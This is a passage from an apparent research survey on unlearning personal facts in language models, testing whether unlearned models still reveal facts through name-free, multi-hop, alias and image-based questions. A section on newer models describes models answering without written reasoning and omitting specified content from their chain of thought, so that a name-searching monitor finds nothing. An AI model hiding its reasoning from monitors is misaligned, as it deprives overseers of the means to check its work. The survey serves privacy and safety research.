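The added text helped only if it left out the middle person's name at least some of the time. When the text always gave the name, the score stayed at about 2%. If that also holds for larger models, an article that mentions "Lena Marsh's husband, born in 1983" would do more to teach a model to join the two facts without writing out the middle step than one that says "Lena Marsh's husband, Jordan Avery, was born in 1983".

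### Facts learned late and facts learned in pretraining

None of these experiments involved withheld facts, so applying their results to withholding is an inference. They suggest that a model is more likely to leak a fact through a two-hop question, without writing out the middle step, if it learned the fact in pretraining, its original training on a huge body of text, than if a developer added the fact later by fine-tuning. The withheld fact is usually the second in the chain, and Zhang and colleagues found that practice matters most for the second fact. Many pages connect Stephen King's novels, family and career with the facts of his life, whereas a private person's date of birth may appear only once, in a form that never requires the model to look it up from a description.

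This could mislead testers who use invented people, such as TOFU's fictitious authors, whom a model learns about only in fine-tuning. If the model couldn't join the facts about them without writing out the middle step before unlearning, a low leak rate on two-hop questions afterwards isn't evidence that the unlearning worked. The tester therefore needs a baseline from before unlearning, and should also test the model with its reasoning written out. Balesni and colleagues' models could answer questions about the study's invented facts once they reasoned step by step, so learning facts only in fine-tuning does little to prevent leaks when a model can write out its reasoning.

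The inference also has a limit. Balesni and colleagues point out that facts learned in fine-tuning and pretraining behave alike in some other respects, including the reversal curse. The important difference may be the variety of contexts in which a fact appears, and a developer could remove that difference by fine-tuning on varied text.

### Longer chains need more data and more layers

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training a model needs to join two, three or four facts without writing out the middle steps. They trained a small GPT-2 model on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", which covered 500 people and 20 kinds of relation, and on questions that chained these facts.

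About 20,000 training questions were enough for the model to answer new two-hop questions almost perfectly. Three-hop questions took ten times as many, and four-hop questions took a hundred times as many. Accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% with 50 times the two-hop amount to 100% with 100 times.

The main reason is the number of possible combinations. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop questions about each person, 8,000 three-hop questions and 160,000 four-hop questions. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones also helped, reducing the data needed to five times the original amount.

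Longer chains also use more layers. Yao and colleagues altered the model's hidden states one layer at a time and found that it looked up the first person in the shallowest layers and each later person further up. They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers. If a model has $L$ layers, each with $H$ attention heads and hidden states of $d$ numbers stored at $p$ bits each, then for some sets of relations it can answer $k$-hop questions only if

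$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

The proof assumes that the model's pattern of attention does not depend on which person the question is about. It counts how much information about the chain of relations can reach the tokens at the end of the prompt. The resulting minimum number of layers grows in proportion to the number of hops, but it is too low to rule out any real model. For GPT-2's smallest version, with 12 heads and 768 numbers stored at 16 bits, the minimum for a four-hop question is 0.0000034 layers. The experiments are therefore better evidence that depth matters.

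This suggests that a longer description gives a model more chances to fail before it reaches the withheld fact. That helps the developer withhold the fact only if the user has no shorter description to offer.

### Newer models

Latent reasoning has improved quickly. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and the much older GPT-4 gave these results on questions about well-known facts, with no written reasoning:

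| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Many of the questions had the same form as one about the birthday of Meridian's head of bridges. One asked for the day of the month on which the best-actress Oscar winner for a film of 1966 was born. The bridge entity is a person described by a role, and the answer is part of a date of birth. Texts seldom mention the joined facts together, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%, so shortcuts can explain only a little of the success.

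The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers are unrelated to the answer, but they give the model more tokens to process before it replies. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. The test supplied the start of the model's reply and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, but a little hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

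Size and training seem to matter a lot. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch, with up to 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. The test gave three people's birth years, said who else was born in the same year as each of them, and asked for one of those other people's birth years. All the facts were in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall them. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The largest transformers scored about 50%, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text.

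OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow much longer chains. One puzzle started from the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name. Astra had to count the letters in his surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 of 20. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. With a still longer description, which started from Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. These were a few of 24 handwritten puzzles, so the percentages are rough. Still, Astra became less accurate as longer descriptions replaced the city's name, though it often answered correctly anyway.

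Astra may have this ability because it is reportedly a looped transformer, as draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Zhang and colleagues' small looped models could combine facts they had seen only separately. If the same is true of large ones, facts that a model learned late, or saw only once, would be much less protected against silent two-hop questions. But looping is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing out their steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and also after some changes to their architecture.

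The UK's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its tests of new models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on the institute's findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

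Even a model that reasons in writing may not write the name. The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their chain of thought, and recent models were better at this than earlier ones. They had trouble doing it over tens of thousands of words, but a question about Lena Marsh's spouse needs only a sentence or two of reasoning. A model could write "her husband was born in 1983", and a monitor that searches for "Jordan Avery" would find nothing.

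## Do unlearned models still reveal facts when the name is left out?

*RWKU* (2024) was the first large test to include questions that leave out the person's name. It covers 200 celebrities who have some of the most-viewed pages on Wikipedia. The researchers had GPT-4 write questions from each person's page, kept only those that the open model Llama 3 8B could already answer, and checked them by hand.

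About half of RWKU's items are adversarial, meaning they are ordinary questions changed in ways that might get around the unlearning. Two of the nine kinds of change can remove the name, either by replacing it with an alias or by reversing the question so that the name is the answer. The other seven include adding background about the person, asking in French, German or Spanish, and telling the model to play a historian.

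The researchers made Llama 3 8B unlearn one person at a time. As a forget set, they used text that the model itself had written about the person. They scored each reply by how much of the right answer's wording it contained, and averaged the scores over 100 people:

| Method | Fill in the blank | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
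| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 |

Ordinary and adversarial questions were about equally easy before unlearning, so the gaps in the later rows reflect what each method failed to cover. The gap is 15 points for gradient ascent but only 4 for NPO. These averages can't show how much the name matters, because most kinds of adversarial question include it. Of the nine kinds, reverse questions were among the four that recovered the most, but alias questions were not. The other three were multiple choice and two ways of pressing the model to answer.

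After refusal training, the model declined most questions about the target person but could still fill in blanks in sentences about them. It also began to decline questions about related people and works, facts the developer wanted to keep, and its score on those questions fell from 85.3 to 45.6. So the refusals did not depend strictly on the target's name.

Many later tests have left out indirect questions. For *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) wrote 20,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictional actors in five languages and required the actor's full name in every pair. *RepSelect* (2026) tests an unlearning method with the RWKU benchmark, but uses only the fill-in-the-blank and ordinary questions for ten people.

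### What does a model lose when the name is hidden?

Before testing unlearned models, Maharjan and Liu measured how well ordinary models answer questions that leave out the name. Each question in ShadowBench describes one trait of an unnamed person and offers four statements, one of which is true of the same person. In one example, the question describes someone who founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000, and the correct statement describes the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. The unnamed person, called the bridge entity, is Jeff Bezos. A model that guesses at random scores 25%.

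The questions cover technology, tennis and acting. In each field, half the questions are about the most popular tenth of entities and half are about the least popular tenth. The precautions against shortcuts lowered Qwen3-8B's score on famous actors from 57% on the first version of the questions to 48% on the second and 44% on the third.

This table compares scores with the name put back, which come first, and scores without it:

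| Group | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, technology | 74.5 → 62.0 | 97.6 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 96.1 |
| Obscure, technology | 56.7 → 56.7 | 89.1 → 76.6 | 91.6 → 80.7 |
| Famous, tennis | 58.0 → 47.8 | 93.4 → 87.3 | 93.4 → 88.1 |
| Obscure, tennis | 56.6 → 53.6 | 85.1 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 79.1 |
| Famous, acting | 54.1 → 44.0 | 96.8 → 95.4 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| Obscure, acting | 40.3 → 41.0 | 77.6 → 56.9 | 78.4 → 61.7 |

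When the name was left out, the two larger models lost the most on obscure actors, where GPT-5.4 dropped by 20.63 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 16.73. On famous actors, GPT-5.4 lost 1.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.6, so a developer who made either model react only to the actor's name would have protected very little. Maharjan and Liu's conclusion that models need the name to retrieve facts reliably is therefore too strong for famous people.

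The format makes the task easier than an open question. The prompt included an instruction to work out whom the question and each option described, along with a worked example about Marie Curie. The models also only had to pick the right fact from the options, rather than produce it.

### Does an unlearned model still recognise the person?

Maharjan and Liu then made Qwen3-8B unlearn Elon Musk. The forget set was 300 questions and answers, all containing Musk's name. They tried three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and gradient difference, which is gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the retain set. For each method, they tried several training settings and chose the one that most strongly suppressed the model's knowledge of Musk without wrecking the model.

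The test includes only questions that the original model had answered correctly by naming Musk in its reasoning, so that model scores 100% by construction.

| Measure | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect questions about Musk, correct | 100% | 58.4% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Reasoning that names Musk | 100% | 93.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| Indirect questions about people to keep, correct | 100% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
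| Direct questions about Musk, overlap with the right answer | 0.311 | 0.272 | 0.282 | 0.112 |
| Direct questions from the retain set, overlap with the right answer | 0.272 | 0.312 | 0.294 | 0.102 |

In one case from the second row, the question described a person who founded the Boring Company to build tunnels. The unlearned model's output identified this person as probably Elon Musk, and the model then chose the option about SolarCity, a solar company Musk had helped to finance.

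The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. They start at 100% because of how the researchers chose the questions, so they can only fall, and a model that had lost everything would still score about 25%. Accuracy also fell to between 74% and 77% on questions about people the model was supposed to retain facts about. Unlearning therefore lowered accuracy only 5 to 18 points more for Musk than for these people. The percentages are consistent with a set of 77 questions, which would give a margin of error of about 11 points, so some of these differences may be noise.

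After gradient ascent and gradient difference, the overlap between the model's replies to direct questions about Musk and the right answers barely fell. This is the bigger problem for Maharjan and Liu's claim that unlearning creates an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model fails direct questions but passes indirect ones.

The overlap for Musk fell after NPO, but it fell just as far for the retain set. When Maharjan and Liu ran NPO more gently, a single pass through the training data already cut the overlap to 0.100 for Musk and 0.092 for the retain set, while the right answers stayed almost as probable as before. That looks more like a change in how the model phrases its replies than like forgetting Musk.

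Perplexity supports their claim better. It measures how uncertain a model is about each token, expressed as a number of equally likely choices, and a higher value means the model gives the text a lower probability. For the right answers about Musk, perplexity in the final versions of the three models rose from 2.5 to 128 after gradient ascent, 70 after gradient difference and 2,531 after NPO. It rose less for the retain set, to 26, 19 and 466. So the training did affect how the models handled Musk in particular, even where their replies hardly showed it.

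Llama 3 8B gave a different result. It almost never named Musk in its reasoning after gradient ascent or gradient difference, and did so on 36% of questions after NPO. Its accuracy on questions about Musk fell to 35–40%, not far above guessing. But its accuracy on questions about people it was supposed to retain also fell, to 37–52%, so the methods had damaged the model generally.

These tests show that a model can still identify a famous person from a description after unlearning. They are weaker evidence that unlearning blocks direct questions more than indirect ones, because on Qwen3-8B unlearning did not clearly block either kind.

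### Does the model need to write the name?

Maharjan and Liu also checked whether the name in the reasoning does any work. They took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. (No whole number of questions out of 50 gives 63%, so this may be an average of several runs.)

They call this direct causal evidence that the model uses the name as a bridge. The result fits experiments in which models combined facts better when they wrote out the middle step. However, an unusual instruction can disrupt a model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to the name. Banning an irrelevant word from the reasoning would have shown how much the instruction itself disrupted it.

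The 63% is more worrying than the drop for a developer whose monitor searches the reasoning for the name. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know, a score of 63% would mean it still knew the answer to about half of the questions. The monitor would have found nothing in those cases, assuming the model obeyed the instruction.

### Obscure people: memory or guesswork?

The same researchers repeated the test with NPO on other people, both famous and obscure:

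| Person unlearned | Correct | Reasoning names the person |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, technology (Musk) | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Famous, tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| Famous, acting | 36.6% | 76.7% |
| Obscure, technology | 90.0% | 0% |
| Obscure, tennis | 60.0% | 0% |
| Obscure, acting | 62.5% | 0% |

Maharjan and Liu think facts can leak in two ways. With famous people, the model infers the name and uses it. With obscure people, they argue, it links one trait directly to another without identifying anyone. They consider the second way the greater privacy risk because a filter or monitor that looks for names would miss it.

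The figures for obscure people can't support that conclusion. ShadowBench has only 8 to 11 questions per obscure entity on average, so a score of 90% may mean nine right answers out of ten. A model picking at random would rarely do that well, but a model that uses clues in the question could do better than random without knowing anything about the person. For example, if a description mentions computer chips and only one option does, the model can guess that option.

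Before any unlearning, Qwen3-8B probably answered questions about obscure people by picking whichever option seemed to fit the description. It scored 56.7% on obscure technology entities both with and without the name, and the name made no real difference for obscure actors either. The name should have helped if the model were recalling facts about these people, so it probably knew little about them. A model that had unlearned a person could guess in the same way.

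ShadowBench lacks a never-trained control, which would settle the question. The result for the famous actor is also less alarming than it first appears. Although the model named the actor in three-quarters of its reasoning, its score of 36.6% is close enough to the 25% expected from chance that guessing could plausibly explain it.

### Damping the entity's signature

Mahmood and colleagues developed ERUF, a three-stage unlearning method that targets the model's internal signature of an entity and not just the entity's name. They tested it on 11 music acts, including Taylor Swift, Eminem and Queen.

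1. From the activity in the model's MLPs on 5,824 prompts, they worked out each act's signature, which is a direction in the hidden states.
2. They added a small component that damps a hidden state along that direction and leaves the rest of it alone. The damping depends on $z$, the number of standard deviations by which the signature is stronger than usual. Its strength is

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.6(z-3)}}.$$

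The strength is 4% at $z = 1$, 50% at $z = 3$ and 96% at $z = 5$, so text that has little to do with the act passes through almost unchanged.

3. Whenever the damping switched on, they saved the prompt, the damped reply and the original model's reply. They then trained a small set of added weights to prefer the damped replies and to give less probability to the original facts and to the act's name. After this training, the model no longer needs the damping component.

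Llama 3.1 8B was tested with nine kinds of question. A description might mention a South Asian singer known for romantic Bollywood songs, and a relation clue might mention a Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady. In masked-name questions, a placeholder replaced the name. The aliases were less strict about leaving out the name, since one was "T. Swift", which contains the surname.

The table shows how often the model revealed the act, under a rule explained below. OPT-OUT, SimNPO, ReGLU and LUNAR are existing unlearning methods.

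| Kind of question | Before | OPT-OUT | SimNPO | ReGLU | LUNAR | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.1% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 54.6% | 78.8% | 12.9% |
| Alias | 88.9% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 69.7% | 22.5% |
| Description | 69.7% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 71.2% | 21.3% |
| Relation clue | 79.0% | 55.1% | 90.9% | 72.7% | 68.7% | 15.5% |
| Masked name | 40.0% | 45.5% | 38.2% | 63.6% | 49.1% | 21.7% |
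| All nine kinds | 63.89% | 54.41% | 74.63% | 72.12% | 70.22% | 20.15% |

ERUF did best on every kind of question. Its worst results were on prompts that pressed the model to answer (34%) or asked for the answer in another language (33%).

The comparison is less informative about the other methods than it seems. Three of the four scored worse than the model before unlearning, and OPT-OUT, SimNPO and LUNAR hardly reduced leaks on direct questions. Their results therefore can't show whether a model that does withhold facts on direct questions would reveal them when a question leaves out the name. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tuned these methods for such questions.

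Only ReGLU shows the expected pattern, cutting the rate on direct questions from 77% to 55% while the rates for aliases and descriptions rose. ReGLU also works on the model's internal representations, so that approach does not by itself prevent this pattern.

The rule for counting a leak is also loose. A reply counted if it contained the act's name or an alias, if it contained at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or if the model gave words tied to the act at least 2% of the probability as it began its answer. A reply might count just because it repeated part of the question.

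The rate when counting only names and aliases was 32% before unlearning, 9.57% after ReGLU and 9.54% after ERUF. Although the two methods tie on this stricter measure, ERUF has a practical advantage because it left the model's perplexity on harmless text almost unchanged, while ReGLU raised it by 51%.

ERUF appeared less effective when tested with questions from another source. RWKU includes four of the same musicians, and Mahmood and colleagues asked its questions before and after applying ERUF. The average score fell from 0.74 to 0.36 on ordinary questions, from 0.54 to 0.28 on adversarial ones and from 0.79 to 0.60 on fill-in-the-blank ones. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell only from 0.90 to 0.80. So a good deal of knowledge remained that the researchers' own questions had not revealed.

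The results also vary between models. Qwen 8B almost stopped naming the acts after ERUF, but the probability it gave to associated words at the start of its answers rose to 11 times the original level. Mahmood and colleagues think ERUF hid the knowledge instead of weakening it. They ran the full set of nine kinds of question only on Llama 3.1 8B, so nobody knows how well descriptions would work on Qwen 8B.

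Even so, with ERUF, the leak rate was only slightly higher for questions that used an alias, a description, a clue or a masked name (16% to 22%) than for direct questions (13%), which fits the entity hypothesis. Without a never-trained control, it is unclear how many of the remaining leaks are real, since the rule might occasionally flag a leak even in a model that had never been trained on text about Eminem.

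### When a photograph replaces the name

Someone with a photograph of Jordan Avery can ask for the engineer's date of birth without using a name or a description. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of question on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

The researchers invented 60 people and made about 24 images for each, including faces, fingerprints and documents such as medical records. They fine-tuned the models on 10,050 direct questions and answers about these people, had them unlearn five of the 60, and tested them with 4,860 questions not used in training. The original models had never encountered these people, so they serve as controls.

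Most of the unlearning methods barely changed the answers to direct questions. The most effective was MMUnlearner, which changes only the weights that matter most for the people to forget. These are its results on two sizes of the model Qwen3-VL, when the researchers applied it to the part that processes language:

| Model and question | Never trained | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
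| 4B: facts, given a name, face or fingerprint | 10.5% | 98.6% | 44.8% |
| 4B: who the person is, given a fact or an image | 20.9% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| 4B: questions that go through a related person | 24.4% | 71.1% | 75.6% |
| 4B: facts about people to keep | 9.5% | 100% | 93.7% |
| 8B: facts, given a name, face or fingerprint | 8.1% | 98.6% | 14.3% |
| 8B: who the person is, given a fact or an image | 13.6% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
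| 8B: questions that go through a related person | 28.9% | 71.1% | 33.3% |
| 8B: facts about people to keep | 7.7% | 100% | 64.0% |

The unlearned 8B model had a leak rate of 33%, close to the 29% of a control model that had never seen the people. Unlearning had removed nearly everything the 8B model knew about the five people, along with about a third of the facts about everyone else. The unlearned 4B model kept most of what it was supposed to keep, but it leaked far more than its control. Unlearning did not help at all on questions that went through a related person.

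After the same kind of unlearning, the 2B version revealed 25% of the facts when the question gave the name, 41% when it gave a fingerprint and 55% when it gave a photograph of the face. At least one of the three worked for 71% of the facts, so a tester who used only names would have missed most of the leaks.

Unlearning sometimes suppresses facts more when a person is identified by an image than by name. After Sun and colleagues applied MMUnlearner to the image-processing part of another model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, the model still answered 74% of the text questions it could answer before and 54% of the visual ones. In both cases, how well the model withheld facts depended on how the person was identified.

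Reverse questions often survived too. Sun and colleagues took pairs of a person and a fact that the models had known in both directions before unlearning, and compared the two directions afterwards:

| Model | From person to fact | From fact to person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 4% | 60% |

This fits the idea that models store the two directions separately. But the pattern was reversed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where every reverse question failed while questions from person to fact still worked for 20% of the pairs. A tester therefore has to ask in both directions.

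Hiding the name on a document made little difference. Across the models, after unlearning with MMUnlearner, about 54% of the previously correct identifications remained correct when the clue contained an explicit identifier, and 52% when it contained a masked name or only context. The models could apparently recognise a record from its layout and other details.

How often a fact leaked also depended on how easy it was to guess. A fact counted as leaked if any route worked. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and method, gender leaked every time and medication 99% of the time, but 41 of the 60 people took no medication, so "none" was usually right. Dates of birth leaked 41% of the time, addresses 32% and identity numbers 31%. These are hard to guess, so their leaks are better evidence that the model retained information about the person.

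Sun and colleagues also report that unlearning can make it easier for a model to link two images of the same person. Qwen3-VL 2B confirmed 70% to 93% of such pairs after MMUnlearner, compared with 43% before. This finding is less convincing, because the model may just have become more inclined to agree. The right answer to every question was "yes", and the model also said yes more often about the people it was supposed to remember.

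Sun and colleagues also repeated the experiment with one person to forget instead of five, and the leak rate was higher with five in 16 of 20 comparisons. On the 4B model, the leak rate for questions that went through a related person was 11% with one person to forget and 76% with five. However, forgetting one person did more damage to the rest of the model's knowledge, so part of the difference may come from the method changing the model more in those runs. Either way, a test on a single person, like the one on Musk, is a poor guide to how a model will behave after a developer has processed many erasure requests.

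## Do unlearned models still answer multi-hop questions?

The tests in the previous section mainly leave out a name. A tester can also ask for something that follows from a removed fact. If a model has unlearned which country Tom Cruise is a citizen of, the tester can ask which continent Cruise's country of citizenship is on. The model would normally use the removed fact as a middle step to answer this question.

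### Building a test from linked facts

Many of these tests start from a set of questions that Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built from Wikidata. They write each fact as a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and an object $o$, and join facts into a chain in which each object is the next subject:

$$(s_1, r_1, o_1), (s_2, r_2, o_2), \dots, (s_n, r_n, o_n), \quad \text{where } o_i = s_{i+1}.$$

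For example, Andrew Stanton created *WALL-E*, he works for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, and it includes neither Stanton's name nor Pixar's.

Zhong and colleagues built chains of facts from 37 kinds of relation, using only well-known entities. They dropped any chain containing a fact that the open model GPT-J could not recall, and had ChatGPT write three questions for each remaining chain. The main part of the set has 9,218 chains of two to four facts.

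Changing one fact in a model mostly did not change the answers that depend on it. After edits with a method called ROME, GPT-J gave the new fact 88.3% of the time when asked for it directly, but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of them correctly.

To test unlearning, researchers remove one link in a chain of facts, instead of changing it, and check whether the model still gives the original answer. Take the chain from Lena Marsh to her spouse Jordan Avery to Avery's date of birth. If they remove the date, asking when Marsh's spouse was born is an indirect question about the withheld fact. If they remove the marriage, the same question tests whether the model still uses the marriage. Neither version tests whether a model can deduce a removed fact from related facts that remain, which *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats as a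 separate weakness.

### Should the longer answer go too?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that has unlearned Cruise's citizenship should also be unable to say which continent his country is in. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) say in *FaithUn* that it should. They call unlearning superficial if the model can still answer a question that depends on a removed fact.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) apply the same rule in their experiments in *Breaking Chains* but accept that it is open to debate. Every fact connects to others, so nobody has settled how many hops a developer should remove. They warn that trying to train away all the connected facts could be catastrophic for the model.

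The strict definition of unlearning does not clearly support the rule either. Training data without any statement of Cruise's citizenship would still mention his American birthplace and career, so a model trained on it would probably place his country in North America.

For a developer who wants to withhold a fact, how much the answer to a multi-hop question reveals matters more. A model that says the currency of someone's country is the US dollar has almost named the country, but if it says only that the country is in Europe, dozens of possibilities remain.

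A vague answer is also weak evidence that the removed fact survived. Choi and colleagues cite a garbled question about the continent linked to Castres Olympique, a French rugby club. Before any unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B replied that the United Kingdom is in Europe, which they count as the right continent reached through the wrong country.

### Removing one link

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues removed 523 of the single facts in MQuAKE (5%). The affected multi-hop questions had 2.3 hops on average, usually with one of those hops removed. They measured probing accuracy, the share of questions for which the model ranks the right answer first.

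Without further training on the retain set, every method wrecked the model. With NPO alone, Llama's accuracy on direct questions fell to 11.0% for facts to forget and 14.1% for facts to keep. These are the results for NPO combined with retain training:

| Model and kind of question | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Facts to keep, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 99.2% | 66.8% | 94.4% |
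| Llama 3.1 8B, multi-hop | 98.1% | 90.0% | 95.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, direct | 89.1% | 36.6% | 73.3% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, multi-hop | 81.4% | 88.5% | 90.2% |

After unlearning, Llama still answered 90.0% of the multi-hop questions, but also two-thirds of the direct ones. The unlearning was weak, so this result is little evidence of whether strong unlearning would carry over to multi-hop questions.

Phi is the clearer case because it lost more than half of the direct answers while its multi-hop accuracy rose. Accuracy also rose on multi-hop questions about facts to keep, so the retain training probably caused the rise. Choi and colleagues suspect that Phi had not fully learned this material before unlearning. After unlearning, Phi scored 37 points lower on direct questions about facts to forget than on those about facts to keep, but the gap on multi-hop questions was less than 2 points.

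Probing accuracy is a generous measure, however. Llama scored 98.1% on multi-hop questions before unlearning, but its written replies contained on average only 29.2% of the right answer's wording. On this second measure, Phi's multi-hop score fell from 52.6% to 26.9%. Its score on questions about facts to keep also fell, from 53.8% to 31.9%, so most of the drop was general damage. After unlearning, the gap between facts to forget and facts to keep was 5 points for multi-hop questions and 19 for direct ones. Both measures therefore suggest that unlearning carried over poorly to multi-hop questions, but Phi's probing accuracy of 88.5% greatly overstates how often it wrote out the right answers.

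Removing more facts did not solve the problem. When Choi and colleagues raised the share of facts removed to 10%, multi-hop accuracy fell further, but it fell similarly for questions about facts the model was meant to keep.

### Splitting the question before answering

Choi and colleagues' remedy, MUNCH, turns a multi-hop question back into direct ones:

1. GPT-4o splits the question into parts. A question about the occupation of Sydney's head of government becomes one about who holds that post and another about "that person's" occupation.
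2. The original model, from before unlearning, answers each part in turn.
3. The unlearned model calculates how probable it finds each answer. The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so improbable answers score high.
4. If any part scores above a threshold, MUNCH refuses to answer. Otherwise, it gives the original model's last answer.

MUNCH also keeps a list of the removed facts. If a part closely resembles one of them, it can skip the uncertainty calculation.

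MUNCH cut Llama's accuracy on multi-hop questions about facts it was meant to forget from 90.0% to 7.4%, and Phi's from 88.5% to 10.8%. It also made the models refuse more harmless questions. On multi-hop questions about facts they were meant to keep, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.2% for Llama and from 90.2% to 76.8% for Phi.

These are large improvements, but MUNCH is closer to an output filter than to unlearning. The developer must keep running the original model, whose weights still contain every removed fact, and must also store those facts in a list. That would be hard to reconcile with a legal duty to erase them. The list may also explain much of MUNCH's success, since unlearned Llama still ranked the right answer first for two-thirds of the direct questions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that MUNCH does not erase multi-hop knowledge and that someone might still extract it.

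### Suppressing an answer or a fact

FaithUn gives further evidence that unlearning carries over poorly to multi-hop questions, even when the question contains the person's name. It covers 200 famous people and has 664 direct questions, 1,992 paraphrases and 1,714 multi-hop questions. The models choose among three options, so guessing scores about 33%. Yang and colleagues stopped the unlearning once accuracy on the direct questions fell to that level.

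Their multi-hop score combines accuracy on questions that depend on removed facts, $a_f$, with accuracy on questions that do not, $a_k$:

$$\frac{(100-a_f)+a_k}{2} = 50 + \frac{a_k-a_f}{2}.$$

A score of 50 therefore means the model did equally well on both kinds, whether it answered all of them or none. For the small open model Gemma 2 2B, the score was 48.7 before unlearning, 49.5 after NPO, and 53.2 after gradient ascent with retain training.

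Rearranging the formula gives the difference between the two accuracies, which can be set beside a similar difference for paraphrases. A larger number means that the model lost more of what it was supposed to forget than of what it was supposed to keep:

| Method | Paraphrases | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.2 points | −2.7 points |
| NPO | 22.1 points | −1.0 points |
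| Gradient ascent with retain training | 43.6 points | 6.4 points |
| KLUE | 46.3 points | 16.3 points |

(The paraphrase column compares paraphrases of questions to forget with direct questions to keep.)

Yang and colleagues think unlearned models can still answer multi-hop questions because many unlearning methods make the original answer less probable, whatever the question. After a model had unlearned that Khloé Kardashian was born in Los Angeles, the probability it gave to Los Angeles as the singer Jamie Grace's birthplace fell from 0.56 to 0.26. A multi-hop question has a different final answer, so this may not affect it. When the researchers used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, the probability it gave to the currency of her country stayed at 0.576.

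KLUE, their own method, is designed to avoid this. It finds the neurons that matter for a fact, discounts those that would favour the same answer to unrelated questions, and changes only the top 5%. This lowered the currency's probability to 0.22, but KLUE still worked much less well across all the multi-hop questions than on paraphrases.

Stronger unlearning can remove the multi-hop answers too. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, trained models to forget Wikidata facts using only direct questions, then tested them on chains of up to three facts. They reported how much of the right answer's wording was missing from each reply. Converted to show how much remained, the results are:

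| Method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, multi-hop | Mistral 7B, direct | Mistral 7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.6% | 88.8% | 74.7% | 41.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 76.5% | 84.5% | 1.5% | 22.2% |
| NPO | 36.5% | 59.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| NEDS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On Llama, NPO removed about 61% of the overlap on direct questions but only a third on multi-hop questions. On Mistral, it removed almost all of both without lowering the score on facts the model was meant to keep. Gradient ascent on Mistral removed almost as much of the direct overlap as NPO did, but left about half of the multi-hop overlap. So unlearning that works on direct questions may not work on multi-hop ones, though some combinations of method and model work on both.

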